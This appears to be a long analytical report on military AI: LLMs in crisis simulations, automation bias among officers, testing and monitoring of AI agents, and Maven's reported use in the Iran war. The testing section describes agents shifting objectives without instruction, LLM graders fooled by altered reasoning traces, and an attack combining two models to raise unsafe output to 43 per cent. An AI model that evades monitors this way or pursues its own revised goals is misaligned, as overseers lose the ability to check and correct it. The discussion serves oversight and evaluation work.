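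Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six recent models with groups of students in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, which is about the level expected by chance. Each decision had three to six options, so random picking would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Part of the fall probably comes from the mix of exercises, because the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had no second round. The students' choices were also not necessarily right.

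The models' explanations in that study were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even though all six chose more severe actions in the second round. Payne found a starker case, in which GPT-5.2 described a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". An officer who judged a plan by the tone of its justification could badly underestimate how much force it involved.

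### How the set-up can produce the result

Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera's simulated crisis with a small model, Mistral-7B, and changed only how they ran the model. The temperature setting controls how random the model's word choices are, and lowering it from 1.0 to nearly zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. A short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

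Their results show that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed. But they tested only one small model and did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims. An instruction that halves escalation could also make a model advise restraint to a unit that needs to return fire. And if a few dozen words can reduce escalation, a carelessly written briefing can presumably increase it, as the added sentences did for three of Jensen's eight models.

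The rules of a simulation can produce dramatic results by themselves. Payne's game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised attacks. This rule caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had made extreme choices in both, but only Gemini, in the third, chose all-out war deliberately.

A fixed list of options can also hide what a model would have recommended. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time on escalation questions. On arms control questions, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. With the original list, the models could only choose between cooperating and refusing.

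### From national crises to staff work

In most of these experiments, the model acts as a head of government or advises one, and its main decision is how much force a country should use. A model that summarises patrol reports or drafts the supply annex of an order does not make that decision, so a high rate of nuclear threats in a game is weak evidence of how often a model will make errors such as miscounting ammunition. Errors in these staff tasks are also easier to identify, because an officer can compare a summary with the reports.

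Narrower questions also seem to produce more consistent advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) describes a test in which five older models gave advice in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Their answers to the same question differed in substance as well as in phrasing. The answers differed less when the question was how to respond to one specific incident, perhaps because fewer answers were reasonable. The consistency of the newer models Jensen tested similarly depended on the question. All five answers agreed on 43 per cent of escalation prompts, 65 per cent of arms-control prompts, and 99 per cent of prompts about whether a country should seek nuclear weapons.

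The evidence on target selection applies more directly, since tools that recommend targets already exist. Drinkall's breach rates are a reason to test such tools for proposals of unlawful strikes, particularly late in a long session. The rates don't predict how often a fielded tool would make such proposals, because its instructions would include rules of engagement and lawyers would review its recommendations.

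The method would also work well for a brigade staff, who could give a model the same order five times, with the paragraphs rearranged and the units renamed, and see whether it still recommends the same crossing site. The test takes a few minutes and doesn't require an agreed right answer. The staff would have to test the version of the model that the brigade has, because Jensen and colleagues warn that a product with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the base model.

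### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads people either to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

Both over-reliance on automation and aversion to it can lead to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people in total after Patriot air-defence systems misidentified aircraft. The causes included a habit of relying on the automatic settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes as an example of aversion. In 1988 its crew rejected a correct output from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian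 airliner.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

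People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Among those given AI advice, the rate rose from about 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to a peak of 25 per cent for those with some, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people come to trust AI after learning a little about it and recognise its limits only as they learn more.

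Some of the changes were improvements, so the curve measures reliance on AI, not error. Many participants also had good reason to take advice. In the untimed practice rounds, they averaged 53 per cent on a question with two possible answers, where guessing would average 50 per cent.

### Do trained users do better?

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, they estimate that when the AI was wrong, civilians switched to a wrong answer 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent.

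This is the best direct evidence that military users can resist bad advice, but it doesn't show that training is the reason. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. West Point also selects its students, and they scored 77 per cent in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The cadets still resisted bad advice better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background. But AI background had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice, which counts against the simplest explanation, that lessons about AI made the difference. The cadets' practice in making serious decisions might explain it, or the kind of person who goes to West Point.

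The study is less informative about aversion. It reports nearly identical rates for the two groups, about 45 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice. But it counts as averse everyone who kept their answer when the AI was right, apparently including people who had already given the same correct answer as the AI.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a described system to find which ones change people's answers. The officers' stated trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features.

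Lushenko had earlier reported, in *Trust but Verify* (Modern War Institute, 2024), on an experiment about officers' willingness to fight alongside AI-enhanced weapons. The experiment varied nine features, including how a weapon was used and who oversaw it. It drew nearly 100 responses from a convenience sample, meaning officers who were easy to reach. These officers were generally doubtful about such partnerships in a war with a major power. Their answers suggest that officers are unlikely to start with blind faith in AI, but can't show how the same officers would respond to a plausible but wrong recommendation when tired.

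### What a reviewer needs to catch mistakes

A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the system under review. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out of their error analysis because participants had no way to check the advice. An officer who sees only a model's summary of a drone video is in much the same position, however careful or well trained. Kahn and colleagues also cite a research review that found independent verification was among the most effective protections against automation bias. Explanations were less dependable, and those that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

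Participants in both surveys had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. In a headquarters, analysts often see the machine's label as soon as they look at the picture, so the surveys may underestimate automation bias there. A staff could have analysts record their own identification before seeing the machine's label, at least for strikes near civilians.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. When recommendations arrive faster than officers can check them, the headquarters must add reviewers, slow the software down or leave some recommendations unchecked.

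Reviewers also need to know the system's operating limits as well as its test results. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would be sensible. In the experiment, however, accuracy was random, so an adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right. A well-tested system creates the same problem outside its operating limits, where officers who respect test results could be more easily misled than those who ignore them.

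A system's good record can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were constantly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Deliberately inserting occasional errors in training might therefore keep reviewers alert, though neither of the aircraft surveys tested this.

Finally, a reviewer must be free to refuse. This claim rests on argument and on accidents such as the Patriot's, where the organisation habitually favoured the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues warn that if procedures lead staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, staff can make bad decisions even when no individual is biased. Their survey couldn't measure this pressure, because cadets who kept their own answers had no commander waiting for a target and no quota to meet.

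## What testing can show before and after a system is fielded

Officers who review advice from AI software depend on testers to tell them when the software is likely to be wrong. A test might find no mistakes in 300 trials. Someone must then decide whether that result justifies giving the software to a brigade that will use it months later, in a different place and against an enemy that was not part of the test.

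### From a test result to a reason for fielding

In their August 2026 review of the testing of military AI agents, Richard and colleagues call the justification for fielding a system an assurance case. It has three parts: a claim about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, evidence consisting of what testers observed, and an argument for why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in use.

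Suppose the brigade at the river crossing wants to use an image classifier in the valley in November. It might claim that the classifier misidentifies fewer than one vehicle in 100 there, citing a test in which the classifier made no mistakes on 300 photographs from a training range in July. The brigade then has to show that it has the same version the testers had, that mud and low sun make no difference, that the photographed vehicles resemble the enemy's, and that the testers defined a mistake as the brigade would. If any of these is false, the test result doesn't support the claim, even though the result is accurate.

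*The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), describes the US Army's testing of an augmented-reality headset. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it in battle. The next year, a congressman told a hearing that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. The program had cost about $1.5 billion by then. If officials had set a limit in advance, such results might have stopped the program sooner.

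When the paperwork contains both a requirement and test results, it is harder to notice that there is no argument connecting them. The tests satisfy the process, but nobody has examined whether they apply to the system in use. Richard and colleagues consider this the main danger with agents.

Testers gather data and judge them against stated criteria. An authority that is usually outside the test organisation then weighs that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule, and makes the final decision. A commander in trouble may sensibly accept poorly tested software, provided someone has explained how weak the test evidence is.

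### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can put an upper limit on p by finding the failure rate at which such luck would have only a 5 per cent chance. For 300 trials:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The failure rate is therefore below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

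Now suppose the testers spread the 300 trials evenly over 20 kinds of condition: five kinds of weather, by day and by night, in open country and in towns. Each kind gets 15 trials, and the limit for any one of them is

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 per cent. Both limits can hold at once. A system that failed 18 per cent of the time in towns on foggy nights, and never anywhere else, would have an average failure rate of 0.9 per cent across the 20 conditions. A brigade that had to fight in a town on a foggy night would face the 18 per cent.

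To bring the limit below 1 per cent for every condition, testers would need 299 trials without failure in each, or 5,980 in all. Each added factor multiplies the number of trials needed. If testers also distinguished between jammed and clear communications, there would be 40 conditions. The original 300 trials would then allow only seven or eight per condition, and the limit for each would be above 30 per cent.

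Testers can reduce the number of trials by grouping inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour and testing one from each group, by concentrating on the edges between groups, or by choosing trials that cover every pairing of factors but not every combination. They can also ignore factors that don't matter, such as fog when testing software that summarises typed reports. All of these methods depend on knowing the system well enough to say which cases are alike.

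The calculation also requires independent trials, which testers can easily overcount. If the 300 photographs came from 15 flights, and the system tended to succeed or fail on all the photographs from a given flight, the testers would have closer to 15 trials than 300. The limit would then be about 18 per cent even for the average.

### What agents do to the argument

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that the practices make about the system under test, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight.

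| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort its possible behaviour into classes | It devises new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs it will receive | It chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | Its connections to other systems stay fixed | Tools, units and other agents can join after approval |
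| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Early differences affect later steps, and memory can link one run to the next |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | Its objective stays fixed | It changes priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts behave together as they did in separate tests | Agents pass one another free text that nobody specified in advance |
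| Supervisability | An operator understands it and has time to stop it | It can act faster, and on more things, than a person can follow |

Sorting a system's behaviour into classes and testing a sample from each can miss dangerous actions that are classed with harmless ones. For example, a system that reallocates units might propose moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and also moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignment" and samples one may pick the maintenance unit.

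When an agent chooses its own sources, testers can't easily tell what caused a result. If they switch off a radar to see how well the agent that maintains the warships' operating picture copes, the agent may query different ships, which changes its inputs as well as the condition being studied. The agent's memory causes another problem because it mixes inferences with observations, and the officer who takes over the watch inherits both. If the agent guessed on Monday that a contact was a fishing boat, the guess may look like a sighting by Thursday. Current procedures do not require a new test, because the software version has not changed.

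Another of the review's scenarios combines several of these problems. A planning agent receives a campaign objective and drafts courses of action over a long period. It keeps its earlier drafts in memory and delegates work to three other agents, which model supply, strikes and intelligence collection.

Two staffs that give this system the same problem will get different options, even if neither makes a mistake. Variation accumulates over an agent's steps and affects both what a plan contains and how long it takes. Reviewers learn little about the system by approving one plan, so testers would have to measure how widely its plans vary.

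If the enemy moves, the agent might switch from planning to seize a port to planning to protect a supply road, without waiting for instructions. That could be a sensible response to new intelligence or a misreading of what the commander wants, and the new plan may look the same either way.

Finally, the agent combines the three contributions. The supply plan may assume that a brigade is still south of the river, while the strike plan assumes it has crossed. As with the Air Force's linked tools, testing each part separately would miss the fault. In an ordinary headquarters, the supply and operations officers might discover the mismatch when they talked, but that check is lost when the agent does the coordinating.

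Richard and colleagues acknowledge important limits. They could read only public documents, so secret programs may already handle some of these problems, and formal documents leave out much of what experienced testers do. They chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Most of the literature predates military agents, and they ran no trials, so they inferred their conclusions from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods. They give good reasons to expect that test results may not carry over, but they don't estimate how often this would happen or how serious it would be.

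How many of these assumptions hold will depend on the agent's design. Several would largely hold for an agent with a fixed set of tools whose memory operators erase after each task, though such an agent would be less useful. Human staffs also break most of the assumptions, since officers remember, choose their sources, delegate and reinterpret orders, yet armies still judge headquarters by their performance in exercises. But armies have long experience of how officers fail, and officers don't all change at once, as copies of an agent can after a software update.

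### Claims that testing can still support

The practices that Richard and colleagues reviewed do not adequately support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They think more mature methods could support narrower claims. One such claim might be that an agent drafts usable supply plans for one brigade, in one region, from four named databases, and cannot send orders.

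A claim about a system's reliability starts with a defined range of operating conditions. Developers of self-driving cars declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car should work, then sample their tests from that range. This keeps the number of tests manageable, because testers know which conditions they have to cover. The range is harder to define for a system used in a military headquarters, because testers can't list every deception an enemy might try.

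A separate program can enforce some limits even if the agent behaves badly. It checks each action when the agent tries to use a tool and blocks whatever the rules forbid, such as a message to an artillery unit without an officer's authorisation. This checker is much easier to test than the agent because its rules are precise. Software can enforce "Do not reassign the screening unit without approval" if somebody thought of that rule beforehand, but "Produce a sound plan" is too vague for it to enforce.

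Testers also need to examine the steps that led to an answer, since a plan that looks sound may rest on an invented fuel figure. Reading every step is laborious, and language models can do some of it, but they need testing too. In research that Richard and colleagues cite, rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning altered the verdicts. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues recommend such graders for exploration and for sorting cases, but not for certification.

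Variation between runs is easier to measure. Testers repeat a task with the same model version, tools and starting memory, and record the spread. Suppose an agent recommends the upstream crossing in 24 of 30 runs and the bridge in six. If the split in a later 30 runs is 22 to eight, chance could easily explain the difference. A split of 15 to 15 would suggest something has changed. Without this baseline, testers can mistake noise for improvement. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

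Monitoring continues the comparison after fielding. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and regularly give it and the fielded agent the same sample of live inputs. If their answers diverge, the fielded agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause, and engineers can rerun the task with parts of that memory removed to find which part is responsible. The copy is frozen because a baseline that keeps updating can slowly decline along with the agent, and the comparison may then miss the change.

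If monitoring finds a false entry in an agent's memory, correcting it in one place may not be enough. A bridge that the enemy destroyed last week may still be listed as intact in the planning agent's summaries and in copies held by the other agents. Operators need a way to trace and correct those copies before the next plan relies on the bridge.

Retesting normally follows a new software version. Agents also need it when they gain a new tool, data source or partner agent, or when measurements show a change in their behaviour. Approving the new addition on its own is not enough. In one experiment that the review cites, two models each gave an attacker unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Full retests after every small update would be slow. A possible compromise, modelled on medical-device regulation, is for the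 authority to approve a limited range of changes in advance.

Because some changes will escape notice, evidence also needs an expiry date, and a named officer should be responsible for renewing the approval based on it. An approval might lapse after a fixed period (90 days, for example), when the brigade leaves the region, or when an ally's system joins the network, whichever comes first. Nobody yet knows how much change in an agent's behaviour should trigger a retest or withdrawal, which Richard and colleagues count among the important unsolved problems. They see the largest gap in judging whether operators can supervise agents effectively.

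### American practice in 2026

US policy accepts much of this in principle. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, makes assurance one of four pillars of national-security AI. It gave the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days, or until early October, to submit standard test methods.

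It is less clear who should apply such methods. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that the memorandum neither names an office to carry out assurance nor directs funding for it. In practice the work had fallen to the Responsible AI office within the CDAO, which then lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office order. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable, but by August the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed.

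According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that vendors supply. A vendor's score may be accurate, but the vendor has an interest in the result and no particular knowledge of the place where a brigade will use the product. Someone in the military still has to explain why the score should hold there.

The Department of War's January strategy, which set the 30-day target for new models, also lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a 30-day rule to the June memorandum, but the memorandum's public text doesn't contain one.

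Thirty days is enough for a good deal of testing. The 5,980 trials needed for 20 conditions come to about 200 a day, which a language model can easily complete. At five minutes per answer, human scoring would take about 500 hours, or roughly a month's work for three people. Realistic cases and qualified scorers would have to be ready when the model comes out. A month is too short to see how memory affects an agent over a season, or to run crew exercises in several kinds of weather.

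The Pentagon has also cut the office that oversees tests under realistic conditions. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, and made it independent of the people who buy weapons. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with dismissal notices to go out within seven days. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites redundant functions that slowed delivery of systems to troops, and projects savings of more than $300 million a year.

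Sources disagree about how large the Pentagon's testing office was before its reorganisation. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 staff in total. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts. An August letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites a figure of 126 from the same audit's slides. The GAO table also shows a partial recovery, to 45 posts by January 2026.

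The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributed the drop to several factors, not only staff cuts. It also found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it in unfamiliar fields. For about two months, they had no access to test data held by a contractor. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

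Those findings concern weapon programs in general. The auditors did not identify any headquarters AI tool that went into service untested because of the cuts, and many such tools may never have been on the office's oversight list. The list has included some command software, such as the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, which Toh and Ayoub mention. The office does not oversee most programs that use a faster buying route for prototypes. In February 2026, it oversaw 15 of about 110.

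Outsiders also have less information about testing than before. The congressional letter, whose signatories want the cuts reversed, says that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

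### The case for fielding sooner

Hegseth said the reorganisation would ensure "that warfighters get what they need faster", according to DefenseScoop. The argument for speed is serious, because soldiers can die while a useful tool is still in testing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software which warns of drone attacks would save four lives a month, and that testing it would take three months. The delay would lead to 12 deaths. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault, such as blindness to a new type of drone, that would cause 200 deaths before anyone noticed. If the test would find that fault, it would save 20 lives on average, which would justify the delay. If the chance were 5 per cent, the test would save only 10, and the army should field the software at once. Good monitoring also strengthens the case for earlier fielding. If users would discover the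 fault after 50 deaths instead of 200, even a 10 per cent chance of it would not justify the delay.

Using a system in the field also provides evidence that no test can, because only real operations combine the actual enemy and data with a tired staff. Richard and colleagues accept that some evidence about agents can come only from use. The January strategy calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback "within days not years".

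Using a system in the field produces good evidence about its reliability only if someone finds out the right answers. A unit that acts on a false alert may discover the error, but it may never learn what the software missed. After a strike, there may be no way to establish what was in the building. To correct for these gaps, analysts would have to recheck a random sample of cases, including those where the software found nothing. The harm done by mistakes also matters. An army can learn from errors in draft reports to Congress with little harm, but it would learn that a target list was faulty only after killing people.

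Security authorisation, which certifies that software is safe to put on a military network, also causes delay, perhaps more than testing does. Kane and Chaudhry report that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. They propose provisional authorisations with continuous monitoring, while keeping a separate and independent check on whether the software works. Provisional authorisations would save far more time than skipping a month of performance tests.

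Testing can also be faster. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, among them involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short rounds, and collecting users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five, but according to the congressional letter it had carried out none by August. In War on the Rocks, the testing office's last two directors called for new investment in testing that combines modern tools with experienced people. They have a professional interest in testing, but their proposal would address the shortage of expertise that the auditors found.

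A recent Navy exercise off California illustrates the value of finding faults early. Toh and Ayoub write that the Navy struggled to coordinate another company's drone boats running Anduril's software, and halted operations for safety. Anduril said it later fixed the problem, and acknowledged the importance of catching such faults in controlled settings.

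## How AI has performed in exercises and in war

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the largest use of Maven in combat so far. Officials and suppliers have published many figures on its performance there. A figure may measure speed (how long a task takes), volume (how often staff complete it), accuracy (how often the result is right) or military effect (whether the result helps a force achieve its aim). Good performance on one of these is little evidence of good performance on the others. For example, a headquarters could list 1,000 targets in an hour, get a tenth of them wrong, and destroy the rest without making the enemy give up.

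### Targeting in the war with Iran

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days. He also stated under oath that US forces had used over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, together about 38 per cent of the 13,000.

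In Maven, computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An operator selects one, and the software proposes nearby aircraft or other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Stanley said in March that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving each detection between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven at the start, recalled that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is roughly right, putting the data in one place could save more time than any model.

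Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, explained in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the language model inside it was speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding the targets. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that its main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports. Military Times reported that Claude also ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A fluent justification may discourage a hurried lawyer from questioning the target.

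It is also unclear which model should be credited. Most accounts name Claude, but Stanley praised Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in a sworn statement. The statement was part of a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses xAI of running gas turbines at a data centre without permits, so evidence of Grok's military value would help the company. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that Stanley credited Maven with enabling the 2,000 strikes, while Common Dreams reports the same quotation as being about Grok.

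It is harder to establish how much of the tempo came from AI. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If it was close to double, forces without Maven in 2003 came much nearer to the 2026 rate than a tenfold increase implies.

The larger ratio resembles an estimate by an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which Steckler repeats. The official said that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude was part of Maven. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, presents the 5,000 estimate of processing capacity as the number of targets that America can identify and hit in a day. US forces averaged far fewer in Iran, about 342 a day (13,000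 targets in 38 days). Aircraft, munitions and commanders' choices probably limited the campaign more than processing speed did.

Manson made a similar point to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the thousand strikes on the first day weren't necessarily the result of AI. Planners can prepare targets for an opening attack months ahead, and software that finds moving targets in minutes adds little to that list. The published totals don't show how many targets staff prepared before the war and how many they found during it, which would help to separate the effect of AI from that of advance planning.

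The claims about speed are vague. In his testimony to Congress, Stanley said the tools had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and a page later that synchronising targeting across the region now took hours instead of weeks. He didn't define the start or end of either process. His September claim about satellite images, reported in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), is clearer. He said commanders who used to wait hours for new images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

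Some of the speed comes from removing people. When Manson studied Maven in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in the decision cycle where a person acted. Software was replacing the person at three of them and reducing the person to a supervisor at a fourth. People still made the final decision to strike. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

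None of these figures measures the share of targets that staff identified correctly. The White House said that every target was a legitimate military one, but news organisations reported destroyed civilian buildings, and a strike on a school at Minab on the first day led to an investigation. At the conference where he gave the 13,000 figure, Stanley said that people and machines checking each other would "drastically reduce" errors, but he gave no error rate for people, machines or the two together.

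The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced in the war and supplied usage figures instead. Classified use rose 89 per cent in a month, and daily use of the language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Staff evidently wanted the software, but heavy use doesn't show that it produced good results. A model that needs three attempts to write a usable summary uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time.

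### Results from exercises

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. CSET's case study *Building the Tech Coalition* reports that in 2023 and 2024, the corps used a targeting cell of about 20 people to match the artillery efficiency of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

A hundredfold cut in staff is too large to dismiss, but the comparison is between an exercise using the technology of 2024 and a war fought with that of 2003. Faster networks and shared digital maps would have reduced the staff over twenty years even without AI. Tech Brew also applied the figure beyond its evidence, writing that AI was apparently helping to reduce the team to about 20 people in Iran, where the campaign was far larger than any the exercises had simulated.

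During African Lion 2026, an exercise in Morocco by the United States and 30 partner nations, staff in an operations centre at Agadir used Palantir's software to direct artillery on a mock battlefield hundreds of miles away (CBS News, 2026). Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said his staff made one decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire.

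That is 40 to 60 times faster, but only for one decision, and the slower time is an officer's estimate of how long it used to take. Timing a staff without the software on the same problem that week would have been a fairer comparison. CBS News did not report whether the staff using the software chose the right target. More than a dozen defence companies were also at the exercise to show soldiers their products, so the drill was partly a demonstration.

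Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, warns that exercises may overstate how ready a tool is for battle if they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy. In an exercise, unlike in war, the organisers know where every target is, so they could score each choice as right or wrong, but these reports give no such scores. The three-minute figure would be much more informative alongside the number of correct decisions out of 50.

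### Logistics, staff work and warnings to aircrews

US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, built its own tools during the war. For the first time, data scientists and engineers sat with the uniformed staff on the operations floor. When staff brought them a problem, they had 24 hours to build a basic working tool in Maven, and they improved the tool afterwards. They built about 33 tools in the first two weeks. This account comes from The Vanguard USA's summary of an interview that the command's chief data and AI officer gave to DefenseScoop. The Vanguard USA found no second source for the figures.

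One tool summarised State Department cables that might affect Transcom's work, such as a country's refusal to let military aircraft land or fly over it. Other tools predicted demand for munitions from usage data, or filled gaps in records of fuel and of the condition of aircraft and boats. When Spain blocked access early in the war, Transcom used AI agents to assess airfields.

Another tool summarises the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in about 15 seconds. The officer said this used to take four to five hours of staff time. Checking the summary uses some of the time saved, but a half-hour check would still leave a saving of about four hours a day. If nobody checks it, the commander may not learn about something it left out, such as a delayed tanker.

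About half of the 33 tools remain in use. That is better evidence than the 15 seconds because it reflects what staff kept after trying the tools in real work, though it doesn't measure accuracy. The rest may have failed, or they may have been built for a question that mattered for only a week. Each tool took a day to build, so abandoning half wasted little work, but tools built that quickly also get little testing. A cable summary that missed a new ban on overflights could send a cargo aircraft towards closed airspace.

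The war also exposed a problem in planning munitions use, which faster targeting makes worse. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations using a 90-day view of its munitions. A force that struck 342 targets a day with one munition each would use about 31,000 in that time. Software that proposes strikes without accounting for future stocks can therefore leave the force short of munitions, even if the strikes it proposes are sound.

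Air Force Special Operations Command offers the clearest case in which seconds could save lives. Its commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told a Senate committee in May that a small team had used AI since the first day of the war to warn aircraft of Iranian threats. Seck (2026) explains in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that the tool converts top-secret intelligence to the lower "secret" level that crews may see and sends it to cockpits and drone control stations. This took people 20 to 30 minutes, but the tool does it in two to three seconds.

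A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, far enough to enter the range of a missile battery before the warning arrives. Faster warnings therefore plausibly protect aircraft. Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", but he did not publish the data. To estimate the number saved, analysts would have to judge which warned aircraft would otherwise have flown into danger and how many of those the Iranians would have hit. Iranian fire still brought down an F-15E and an A-10.

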